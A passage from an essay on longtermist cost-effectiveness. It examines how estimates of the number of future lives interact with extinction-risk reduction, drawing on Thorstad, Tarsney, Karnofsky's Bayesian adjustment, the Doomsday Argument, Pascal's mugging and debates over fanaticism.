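N cancels out of a comparison between two options only if both scale with it in the same way. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord expresses the value of the future as its average value at any one time multiplied by its duration. He notes that some actions scale with only one of these factors, so comparing them requires knowing the relative size of the two factors.

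Suppose one action would make the future last a century longer, and another would add a million lives to every century. The table compares the two actions in three of the scenarios from Newberry's estimates of future lives.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Gain from one more century | Gain from a million more lives per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, judged by other mammals | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
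| Earth, judged by mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^19 | 10^14 |

The two actions are equally good in the shortest future. Adding lives to every century is a hundred times better than adding a century if humanity stays on Earth for longer, but adding a century is 100,000 times better if people fill the Solar System. Knowing the total number of future lives wouldn't be enough to choose between them, because a short, crowded future and a long, sparse one can have the same total.

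The value of making every future life 1 per cent better is proportional to N, so N still cancels when we compare it with the value of reducing extinction risk. But improving only the lives of digital minds is worth nothing if they never exist, and could matter more than anything else if they outnumber biological people by a billion to one.

Catastrophes that leave survivors cause a similar problem. Suppose a nuclear war would end any chance of settling space but leave a healthy population on Earth. The war would eliminate nearly all of the future if people would otherwise have filled the galaxy, but only a small part of it if they were never going to leave Earth. A percentage such as Sandberg's 7 per cent therefore depends on a judgement about how large the future would have been, even though N is not in the formula.

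The cancellation can also fail when two actions help in different possible worlds. Suppose advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the future will hold 10^30 lives, most of them digital, and if it doesn't, 10^16. One action lowers the extinction risk by one in a million only if AI arrives, and another does the same only if it doesn't. They lower the risk equally on average, but the first is worth 10^14 times as much as the second because it protects a larger future. This could matter for resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues say that preparing these foods would stop being useful once artificial general intelligence arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology. Their model doesn't allow the future to be larger in worlds where AI arrives.

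### When is a better estimate worth paying for?

Information is useful to a decision only if it might change the choice. Take a donor with $1.2 billion who thinks that 10^14 and 10^18 are equally likely to be the right estimate of N. The average is about 5 × 10^17, which is above the 9 × 10^16 that further asteroid detection needs, so the donor funds detection and expects to save 0.139 lives per $100. A study that revealed the right estimate first would improve on this:

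- if it is 10^18, the donor funds detection and saves 0.278 lives per $100
- if it is 10^14, the donor switches to bed nets and saves 0.025
- the average is 0.151 lives per $100

The donor should be willing to spend up to about 8 per cent of the budget, or roughly $100 million, on the study. The study is useful only if it helps show which side of the threshold N is on. If the two candidate values of N were 10^24 and 10^58, it would be worth nothing, because the donor would fund detection either way.

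One argument for narrowing the range starts from Bostrom's estimate that each century of delay loses 10^38 lives. If that number is extremely speculative but 10^20 is clearly attainable, a solid case for 10^20 might persuade people who dismiss the larger number, and reassure people who already work on existential risk but suspect that the reasons are flimsy. If nobody can make a solid case for much more than Earth can support, people who rely on the astronomical figures should reconsider.

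I think this is right about what persuades people, but someone who strictly maximises expected value would see it differently. To them, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^38 lives is worth 10^29 lives, far more than a guaranteed 10^20. The solid estimate matters more to people who refuse to let speculative possibilities dominate their choices. They would find it useful to know that N is safely above 9 × 10^16, and would have little reason to look for a more exact number.

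No study could settle N in the way the donor would like, but research on d is often more practical, and it helps even when N cancels. For example, the Spaceguard Survey cut the estimated chance of a large impact in the next century from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million by showing that none of the asteroids it found was on course to hit Earth. The result also showed that further searching would be worth much less. The assumptions that an impact has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that warning removes 5 per cent of the risk, have been studied far less, though together they change the cost per life by a factor of 2,000.

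Greaves and MacAskill argue that being able to fund research strengthens their case considerably. Even if no known action does more good than bed nets, society could pay to look for one, or invest the money until one appears. Someone who rejects strong longtermism because the far future is too hard to influence would have to be nearly certain that no such action exists now and that nobody will ever find one. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be done, but research helps only if it finds something and later governments or donors act on it.

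N can also cancel out of decisions about how much research to fund. Suppose a $10 million study might improve how governments spend the next $1 billion on preventing pandemics. The study costs 1 per cent as much as the programme, so it is worth funding if we expect it to make the programme more than about 1 per cent more effective at reducing the risk of extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues reason similarly about resilient foods. In their model, the next dollar spent on these foods is 100 to 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety research, and they suggest that this could be seen as a reason to spend a little money finding out whether a larger programme is justified.

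## Does a larger future come with a smaller chance of affecting it?

The break-even rule multiplies d, the change an action makes in humanity's chance of survival, by N, the expected number of future lives if humanity survives. The lower-bound argument works only if d stays roughly constant as N grows. If d falls as fast as N rises, an estimate of 10^58 lives gives no more reason to act than an estimate of 10^14. There are several reasons to suspect that d falls as N rises, and each has a reply.

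### If the danger never passes

Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, and each century it survives has value v. An action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't change the risk in later centuries.

- value of surviving this century, including the expected later ones = v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r
- increase in the chance of surviving this century = f × r
- gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

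Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, and removing a tenth of it is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also means a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. With 10^10 lives per century, no action limited to this century can be worth more than 10^10 lives, even if the planet stays habitable for a billion years.

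Uncertainty about r doesn't change this. An action that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century at every level of risk, so it is also worth a tenth of a century on average. Averaging over levels of risk restored a large expected number of lives in the earlier estimate because safe worlds have long futures, but in those worlds the action removes very little risk.

Thorstad applies the result to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity programme. Their highest estimate of biological risk is 2 per cent per century, of which the programme removes a hundredth. They multiply this by 10^16 years of future life, while Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 per cent per century and counts only the effect on this century:

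- Millett and Snyder-Beattie: 0.02 × 1/100 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^12 years of life, at 12.5 cents each
- Thorstad: 0.02 × 1/100 × 5 centuries × 10^12 years of life per century = 10^9 years of life, at $250 each

Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. Biosecurity goes from being 800 times more cost-effective than those programmes to two and a half times less cost-effective.

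*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) makes the broader claim that pessimism about existential risk greatly reduces the value of working on it. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth a full century if the total risk is 1 per cent per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent. People who argue that the risk is very high may therefore be unintentionally weakening their own case for working on it.

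The main reply is that the risk may fall. If it drops to a lower level r₂ after this century, survival is worth v/r₂ and the gain becomes f × (r/r₂) × v. A fall from 20 per cent to one in a million makes the gain 200,000 times larger than it would be if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. This is again the time of perils hypothesis, and the value of acting to reduce the risk depends on that hypothesis even more than the expected number of lives does.

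Population growth also raises the value of removing this century's risk. Settlers spreading at a constant speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. If the population grew in the same way, the tenth century would have a thousand times the population of the first. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 600 times as much as the first century if the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, and about 6 million times as much if it stayed at 1 per cent.

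Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that includes growth of this kind. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is certain to add 10,000 years of healthy life. The other goes towards helping humanity survive the next thousand years, after which people settle the stars at a tenth of light speed. Spending on survival is better only if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent.

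### Small changes over a billion years

In Bostrom's example, an action that lowers existential risk by 10^-8 saves a hundred million expected lives on Earth alone. Thorstad objects that the 10^-8 is a change in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion years, while people today mostly affect period risk, the chance of a catastrophe in one century.

The limit of about two in a million per century mentioned earlier comes from asking for a 10^-8 chance of lasting 10 million centuries at a constant risk r:

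- (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8
- r ≈ 8 × 2.303 ÷ 10^7 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-6

Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10^-6, a small error that doesn't affect his point. Either figure is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent feared by many people who work on existential risk.

At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is about 10^-969,000. Removing all of this century's risk would multiply that chance by only 1.25, so nobody alive today could raise it by anything like 10^-8. Later generations would have to make nearly all of the reduction in risk. If this generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later ones would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Thorstad doubts they would do this, since each generation would have to make sacrifices for safety that mostly benefits others, and none could punish its successors for neglecting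 it.

He accepts that Bostrom's claim is misleading rather than strictly false. Whether it misleads depends on what one expects after this century. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a billion years if it survives the next hundred. Raising the chance of that long future by 10^-8 then requires lowering this century's risk by only 10^-7, a far more modest requirement. Someone who expects the danger to pass can use Bostrom's arithmetic unchanged.

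### Being born early

The Doomsday Argument links the size of the future to our own place in it. Suppose you think it equally likely that 10^12 or 10^24 people will ever live. The expected total is then about 5 × 10^23, almost all of it from the larger possibility. But you were born at around position 10^11. If you are effectively a random member of everyone who ever lives, your chance of being born at that exact position is 1 in 10^12 if the total is small and 1 in 10^24 if it is large:

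- odds before considering your position: 1 to 1
- odds afterwards: 10^12 to 1 in favour of the smaller total
- expected lives from the larger total: 10^-12 × 10^24 = 10^12

The larger total now adds only as many expected lives as the smaller one. If the larger total were 10^58 instead of 10^24, it would still add 10^12 expected lives.

The Self-Indication Assumption, the rival principle mentioned earlier, treats you as a random member of all possible observers. A world of 10^24 people has 10^12 times as many positions for you to occupy as a world of 10^12 people, so the odds are even again.

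If two theories of physics fit all the evidence equally well, but the second implies a trillion times as many people as the first, anyone who accepts the assumption must be almost certain of the second theory before doing any experiment to compare them. Some philosophers accept this consequence, and others take it as a reason to reject the assumption.

Newberry's reply that the Doomsday Argument supplies only a starting point is weaker in this example. If the even odds already reflect everything you know about asteroids, engineering and politics, you have no evidence left to correct the result.

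### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson argues that only a few people can be solely responsible for what happens to a very large population, so a person picked at random is unlikely to be one of them. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple version of this argument, in which the chance of having the power to affect 10^n people is about 1 in 10^n. The expected number of people affected is then about one, whatever the size of the population.

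In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and worries that a strict version would make people ignore good evidence. He imagines a physicist whose simple equations explain every observation of dark energy but also imply that our descendants could create an unimaginable number of people. Her colleague rejects the equations, however well they fit, because they would make people alive today too important.

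Yudkowsky thinks the penalty is manageable for a future the size of the reachable universe. He supposes very loosely that it could hold 10^80 centuries of life, and that about 10^11 people have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of the few who decide what happens to the rest is then around 10^-68, roughly the chance of correctly predicting 226 coin tosses in a row. Ordinary experience can overcome a prior that low. If almost none of those centuries contain anything like a room on the early Earth, looking around such a room is enough to show that you live on the early Earth. Being one of the 10,000 or so people who contribute most to humanity's survival lowers the prior probability by only another factor of 10 million.

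This reply shows that you can know you live early, but it doesn't show that the future is large. Early humans in a world with a small future would see the same rooms, so you can't tell from the rooms which world you are in. If you count as a random member of everyone in your world, an early life is far more surprising when the future is vast, and the Doomsday shift returns. The shift doesn't return under the Self-Indication Assumption. The leverage penalty therefore adds little to the Doomsday Argument.

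### Is this the most influential time?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history, a few dangerous centuries that will decide everything afterwards. In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill observes that people who think the long-run future matters most tend to give this idea a probability above 10 per cent.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2022) argues that the claim that we live at the most influential time is extremely unlikely before we look at the evidence, and that the evidence is too weak to overcome this. Suppose, for illustration, that every century is equally likely to be the most influential. The chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000 if humanity lasts a million years and 1 in 10 million if it lasts a billion. To raise the chance from 1 in 10 million to 10 per cent, we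 would need evidence about a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous in important ways, and criticises both of his arguments. For the lower-bound argument, a century's exact rank hardly matters, because even the thousandth most influential century could contain actions whose effect on survival is well above the break-even probability. It is also not obvious that every century is equally likely to be the most influential, because extinction can happen only once and the earliest centuries have the most future left to lose.

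MacAskill's second argument is that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will probably continue to grow. This is a good reason to save some money and knowledge for later generations, who could use them better. It's a much weaker reason to neglect the risk of extinction, because those generations will exist only if earlier ones survive.

### Simulated copies

A large future would have enough computing power to run many ancestor simulations, which are detailed models of the past with conscious people in them. Tomasik argues in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* (2016) that most copies of us might live in short simulations like these. When we help people nearby, our copies do the same, so the good is repeated many times. Our influence on the far future is not repeated, because a short simulation has no far future.

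Suppose a fraction s of all future lives are simulated versions of the roughly 10^10 people alive today. Each of us then has about s × N ÷ 10^10 copies. Using the earlier figure of 0.025 lives saved for every $100 spent on bed nets:

- $100 on bed nets saves 0.025 × s × N ÷ 10^10 lives, counting the copies
- $100 on reducing extinction risk is worth d × N lives
- the two are equal when d = 2.5 × 10^-12 × s

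N cancels out, so the break-even change in probability depends on s, the share of the future spent on simulating us. If s is one in a million, the break-even change is 2.5 × 10^-18 per $100, and the completed asteroid survey, at 5 × 10^-16 per $100, is still 200 times as cost-effective as bed nets. If s is one in a thousand, bed nets are five times as cost-effective as the survey.

There are good reasons to doubt the higher values of s. A civilisation might have no interest in simulating its ancestors, or might think it cruel. A simulation that ends next week also gives a rescued child only one more week of life. In *Summary: Simulation expectation*, which condenses a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, Harris notes that the argument can be no stronger than our belief that simulated people outnumber others. Much of the evidence for that belief comes from the physics we observe, which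 a simulator could have invented.

Even so, a small chance of many simulations is enough to stop the comparison from growing with N. If there is a 1 per cent chance that s is one in a thousand, and no simulations otherwise, the break-even change is 2.5 × 10^-17, however large the future is. People who use the Self-Indication Assumption against the Doomsday Argument have a further problem. The assumption restores the probability of a large future, but it also favours worlds full of simulations, because simulated people count as possible people too.

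### How far to trust a very large estimate

Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, gives a reason for scepticism that does not depend on our place in history. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, its average score, to each beer's real ones. The same adjustment would lower the first restaurant's score to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

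The ten imaginary reviews represent a prior, a belief about what such things are usually like before any particular evidence. Karnofsky proposes treating estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Suppose the value of actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth 1,000, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. The correct adjustment weights each number by one divided by its variance:

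- weight on the prior = 1 ÷ 1² = 1
- weight on the estimate = 1 ÷ 1,000² = 10^-6
- adjusted value = (1 × 0 + 10^-6 × 1,000) ÷ (1 + 10^-6) ≈ 0.001

An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 would shrink to about 0.1, which is a hundred times the adjusted value of the estimate of 1,000. Karnofsky warns that adjustments that look very cautious can still be too small. Assuming a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate of 1,000 is worthless would still leave a value of 0.1, a hundred times too high on his model.

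*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that the bell curve produces this result because it practically rules out large effects in advance. On Karnofsky's prior, a value of 10 is about 10^22 times less likely than a value near 0. The post quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve, such a discovery would have been almost impossible.

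Shulman also derives a "charity doomsday argument" from the prior. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, tracking asteroids was immensely cost-effective. But under the prior, nothing is immensely cost-effective. It would follow that humanity is heading for extinction or a small future, and nobody should conclude that from the distribution of charities' results.

The adjustment depends heavily on how quickly the prior's tail shrinks. A Cauchy distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but the chance of exceeding a large value X falls only in proportion to 1/X. With this prior, the estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.95 instead of 0.001, and an estimate of a million with an error of a million also shrinks to about 0.95. The table shows the adjusted value of an estimate when both the estimate and its error become 100 times larger,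 for priors centred on zero.

| Chance that an action's value exceeds X | Adjusted value of a claim 100 times larger |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 100 times smaller |
| Falls as 1/X^1.5 | 10 times smaller |
| Falls as 1/X | The same |
| Falls as 1/X^0.5 | 10 times larger |

Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the chance of an impact above X falls faster than X rises, and the table shows why. He considered tails that fall more slowly unreasonable because they let the wildest claims dominate every decision. In the comments on his post, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, but denied that either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution is right for cases like these.

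Evidence can support a claim to save very many lives even if the prior falls faster than 1/X, where X is the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars. The reply to Karnofsky considers a prior that falls as 1/X^1.5, with a minimum of 10 lives. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A charity at the higher level does a hundred times as much good but is a thousand times rarer, so a claim to be one needs more evidence. People get enough evidence to overcome worse odds whenever they recognise a friend in a foreign city. The evidence about a charity may not be hard to find either, because most of the million charities are obviously not trying to do anything so ambitious.

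Karnofsky's advice to look for several independent lines of evidence is sensible on any of these priors. Telescope observations and impact records support part of the calculation for asteroid tracking. By contrast, a guess that some project lowers extinction risk by 10^-10, multiplied by 10^50 lives, has almost no evidence to limit how far it should be adjusted. However, if the person who made an estimate had already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, a reader who shrinks it again will end up with too low a figure.

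### What if the action does harm?

The discussion so far has assumed that d is positive, but an attempt to reduce risk could increase it, making d negative. Faster economic growth, for example, might make societies more stable, or it might bring dangerous technologies before anyone can handle them safely. If d is negative, the harm grows in proportion to N, just as the benefit does when d is positive.

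Suppose an action changes humanity's chance of survival by as much per dollar as the completed asteroid survey, but might either raise or lower it. If p is the chance that the action helps, its expected value is (2p − 1) × d × N. The table shows how large p must be for the action to beat bed nets.

| Expected future lives | Lives gained or lost per $100 | Chance of helping needed to beat bed nets |
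|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 10^18 | 500 | 50.0025% |
| 10^24 | 500 million | 50.0000000025% |

On the smallest estimate, the action has to be fairly reliable to do more good than bed nets. On the largest, it is better than bed nets if it is even very slightly more likely to help than to harm, and terrible if it is very slightly more likely to harm, but nobody can judge those chances to ten decimal places for a political campaign or a research programme.

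Yudkowsky argues that when the stakes are very large, we can't assume that good and bad possibilities cancel just because we can't tell which is more likely. His reason is that nothing requires the two probabilities to match exactly, and even a minute difference would dominate the decision. He's right that an exact match would be a strange coincidence, but we still don't know which probability is larger.

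Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. Many people who favour work on existential risk hope that this work avoids the problem, since we can identify some dangers now and see how to reduce them. Thorstad is less confident. If writers on the subject overlooked background risk, falling populations and the difference between period and cumulative risk, they have probably overlooked other things too. The hope also depends on the future being good. If future lives would on average be worse than not existing, preventing extinction would do harm in proportion to their number.

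Learning whether an action helps or harms can be more valuable than acting quickly. With 10^24 future lives and a 51 per cent chance of helping, the action in the table has an expected value of 10 million lives per $100. Finding out first whether it helps, and acting only if it does, would raise this to 255 million.

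## Should tiny probabilities of vast numbers guide a decision?

The lower-bound argument relies on maximising expected value, so people who use it have to average over every future to which they give any credence. They usually offer the smallest estimate as a concession, but they can't choose a single estimate under that rule. When the possible futures differ in size by tens of orders of magnitude, the largest one with a non-negligible credence accounts for almost all of the average.

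The table gives invented credences to four of the futures described earlier.

| Future | Lives | Credence | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a million years | 10^14 | About 99% | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 1% | 10^25 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^45 | One in a million | 10^39 |
| All reachable stars, digital | 10^58 | One in a trillion | 10^46 |

The last row contributes about ten million times as much as the other three together. Its credence would have to fall to 10^-44 for the Earth row to contribute as much. Waiting for a colder universe might multiply the computation by up to 10^30, raising the number of lives from 10^58 to as many as 10^88. A credence of one in a trillion trillion in 10^88 lives would contribute 10^64 expected lives, far more than all four rows combined. Any nonzero credence in infinitely many future lives makes the expected number infinite.

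This matters mainly when the options don't raise the chances of all the futures in the same proportion. Suppose a donor can raise the chance of the Earth future by 5 × 10^-12 or the chance of the 10^58 future by 10^-40. The first is worth 500 lives in expectation and the second 10^18, so an expected-value maximiser must choose the second, which will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, however large, some tiny probability of a large enough good is better.

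### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests how far a more realistic comparison depends on such credences. This is the model mentioned earlier, in which $1 million buys either a sure 10,000 years of healthy life, through public health programmes, or a slightly better chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then settles the stars. The expected value of the second, long-term option is:

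p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s × (t − t₀))] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

| Term | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the chance of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10^-14 |
| t | Years after those thousand years | |
| T | When the last stars burn out | 10^14 years |
| vₑ | Value of life on Earth per year | 6 billion life years |
| vₛ | Value per settled star per year | 300 million life years |
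| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | From star counts |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of light speed |
| t₀ | When settlement begins | 0 |
| r | Yearly rate of events that cancel the effect | Unknown |

The integral adds up the value of every later year, weighted by the chance that the action still makes a difference then. The rate r therefore covers more than extinction. For example, if another intelligent species would have replaced humanity by some date, saving humanity makes no difference after that date.

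Tarsney chooses p to be far too pessimistic. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it spent all its working time on this for a thousand years, and that every hour contributes equally:

- humanity's work over a thousand years ≈ 10^16 hours
- work that $1 million buys, ten people for a year ≈ 20,000 hours
- 20,000 ÷ 10^16 × 1/100 = 2 × 10^-14

The result depends most on r. Inside the Milky Way, settlers moving at a tenth of light speed reach about 9.2 × 10^-8 × t³ stars after t years, and the integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. Leaving out Earth, which adds little here, the calculation is:

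- 2 × 10^-14 × 3 × 10^8 × 9.2 × 10^-8 × 6/r⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10^-12/r⁴ life years
- this equals 10,000 when r ≈ 0.000135 per year

Below that rate, the long-term option is better. Because of the fourth power, a risk ten times lower makes it 10,000 times better, and Thorstad's slower settlement, at 0.5% of light speed, has a limited effect on the threshold. Settlers then reach 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date, but the threshold falls only by a factor of about the fourth root of 8,000, to 0.0000145.

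The next table shows the value of the long-term option as a multiple of the health programmes, with and without settlement.

| Yearly rate r | With settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |

If people never leave Earth, the long-term option is better only when r is below about 1.2 in 100 million, a rate that the evolution of another intelligent species might exceed by itself. The threshold is this low largely because of the value used for p. If p is 10^-10 and there is a hundred times as much value on Earth each year, the threshold rises to 0.006.

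Tarsney then replaces the single values with credences. He gives settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and assumes that r is 1 in 1,000 without it. If settlement happens, he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is 1 in 1,000,000 or less. He also gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance to Dyson spheres that support 10^25 digital people around each star.

| What the credences cover | Joint credence | Multiple of the health programmes |
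|---|---|---|
| Settlement alone | 10^-3 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and low risk | 10^-6 | 47 |
| Settlement and Dyson spheres | 10^-9 | 1,100 |
| All three | 10^-12 | 160 billion |

The Dyson spheres alone make the long-term option about 1,100 times better, and adding the small credence in low risk raises this to 160 billion times. The chance that all three assumptions hold and that the $1 million also makes the difference between extinction and survival is 10^-12 × 2 × 10^-14, or 2 × 10^-26.

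Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes this test if people are willing to maximise expected value. He is uneasy, though, because the result depends almost entirely on minuscule probabilities on some plausible views of the world, but not on others. Someone who puts p at 10^-7 and thinks settlement, Dyson spheres and low risk are each more likely than not might have to ignore a probability of 10^-8 or more before preferring the health programmes. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of Dyson spheres or very fast settlement might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney finds this overconfident, since both look physically feasible, but he admits that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

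### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known example of the problem in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, paying him has the higher expected value.

A number can grow much faster than the probability of a claim about it shrinks. Yudkowsky's post, *Pascal's mugging*, considers formal versions of Occam's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Some very short descriptions pick out enormous numbers. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, three arrows between two threes stand for a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The few extra symbols lower the probability only slightly. The leverage penalty discussed earlier is meant to make the probability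 fall as fast as the number of people grows.

In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a reward for his wallet instead of threatening him. Pascal maximises expected utility and values happy days of life in proportion to their number, so a large enough reward will persuade him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If Pascal thinks the chance of receiving them is one in a quadrillion, the offer's expected value is 1,000 happy days, which he values more than his wallet.

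*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. This advice resembles Karnofsky's adjustment of very large estimates, and both help only if trust in a calculation falls quickly enough as the number in it rises.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* adapts the example to estimates of future lives. A man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it, rather than on magic powers. If 10^58 lives lie ahead, even a 10^-50 chance that a free pint helps humanity survive is worth 100 million lives in expectation.

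Most people would refuse both muggers, but that doesn't mean they should refuse to track asteroids. Observations support part of the asteroid estimate, while nothing supports the claim about the pint, and the pint could just as easily harm humanity's chances. The muggings do show that a probability can be small enough to ignore by common sense and still large enough to change the result of an expected value calculation, so anyone who wants to refuse needs a reason that doesn't also rule out ordinary precautions.

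### Why it is hard to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

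The argument turns on the claim that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. If that is true at every step, and if being better is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. This leaves three choices:

- accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness
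- refuse at least one of the swaps, however large the prize becomes, which they call timidity
- give up transitivity

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Besides turning down attractive trades, a person who rejects it must either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this sensitivity means there must be two probabilities somewhere along the sequence, as close together as you like, where a trivial prize at one is better than an astronomical prize at the other.

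Wilkinson also argues that the person's ranking of gambles would depend on remote events that no choice can affect, including events in ancient Egypt. In the simplest case, the person thinks the total value of the world has an upper limit. If enough good lives have already brought the world close to that limit, saving millions of people now would add almost no value. It seems wrong that a donor should have to study the history of ancient Egypt or distant galaxies before deciding whether to help. Wilkinson's version of this objection assumes, as the total view does, that an outcome with a higher total value is better.

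The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to the Egyptology argument. Wilkinson defends its premises against their objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The dispute has continued in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* by Bottomley and Williamson (2024), published in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*.

Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. One is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who had just won any of the prizes would rather give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every form of fanaticism, whether or not it uses expected value, leads to gambles like this unless it violates an even more basic principle about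 comparing outcomes.

A fanatic also has to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They already prefer a tiny chance of some huge finite good to a smaller one that is certain, and the same chance of an infinite good is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they never stop spending nearly everything on searching for infinite value, even as they become more certain that they will fail.

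The consequences for people today may be less strange, because a surviving and flourishing civilisation seems best placed to find infinite value if there is any. Preventing extinction may therefore look good whether the aim is finite or infinite value. The reasons would still be odd, since the main argument against a catastrophe would be that it prevents the search for infinite value.

A person who rejects fanaticism might still have fanatical preferences. If they handle uncertainty between moral theories by maximising expected utility, any credence in a fanatical theory makes their preferences fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas suggest this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

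### One gamble under four rules

A single example makes the drawbacks of each rule easier to compare. A donor has $1 million, which would save 250 lives if spent on bed nets at the earlier rate of 0.025 lives per $100. The same money would raise humanity's chance of survival by 5 × 10^-12, from about 90 per cent, if spent as effectively as the completed asteroid survey. If humanity survives, it will almost certainly have 10^14 descendants, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will have 10^30, which brings the expected number to 10^24.

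- gain from the ordinary future: 5 × 10^-12 × 10^14 = 500 lives
- gain from the large future: 5 × 10^-12 × 10^-6 × 10^30 = 5 × 10^12 lives

Working on survival comes out 20 billion times as good as providing bed nets when both futures are included, but only twice as good when the large one is left out.

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. What the idea implies for the donor depends on which probability has to be small.

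If the threshold applies to the chance that the donation makes a difference, the figures are 5 × 10^-12 for the ordinary future and 5 × 10^-18 for the large one. A threshold between them excludes the large future but keeps the 500 lives from the ordinary one. A threshold of one in 100,000 excludes both, which makes bed nets the better choice. Two million such donations would together raise humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, but under this threshold every donor would refuse to contribute to a project that a government spending the same $2 trillion might accept. Petra Kosonen considers whether longtermism can survive this kind of discounting in a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

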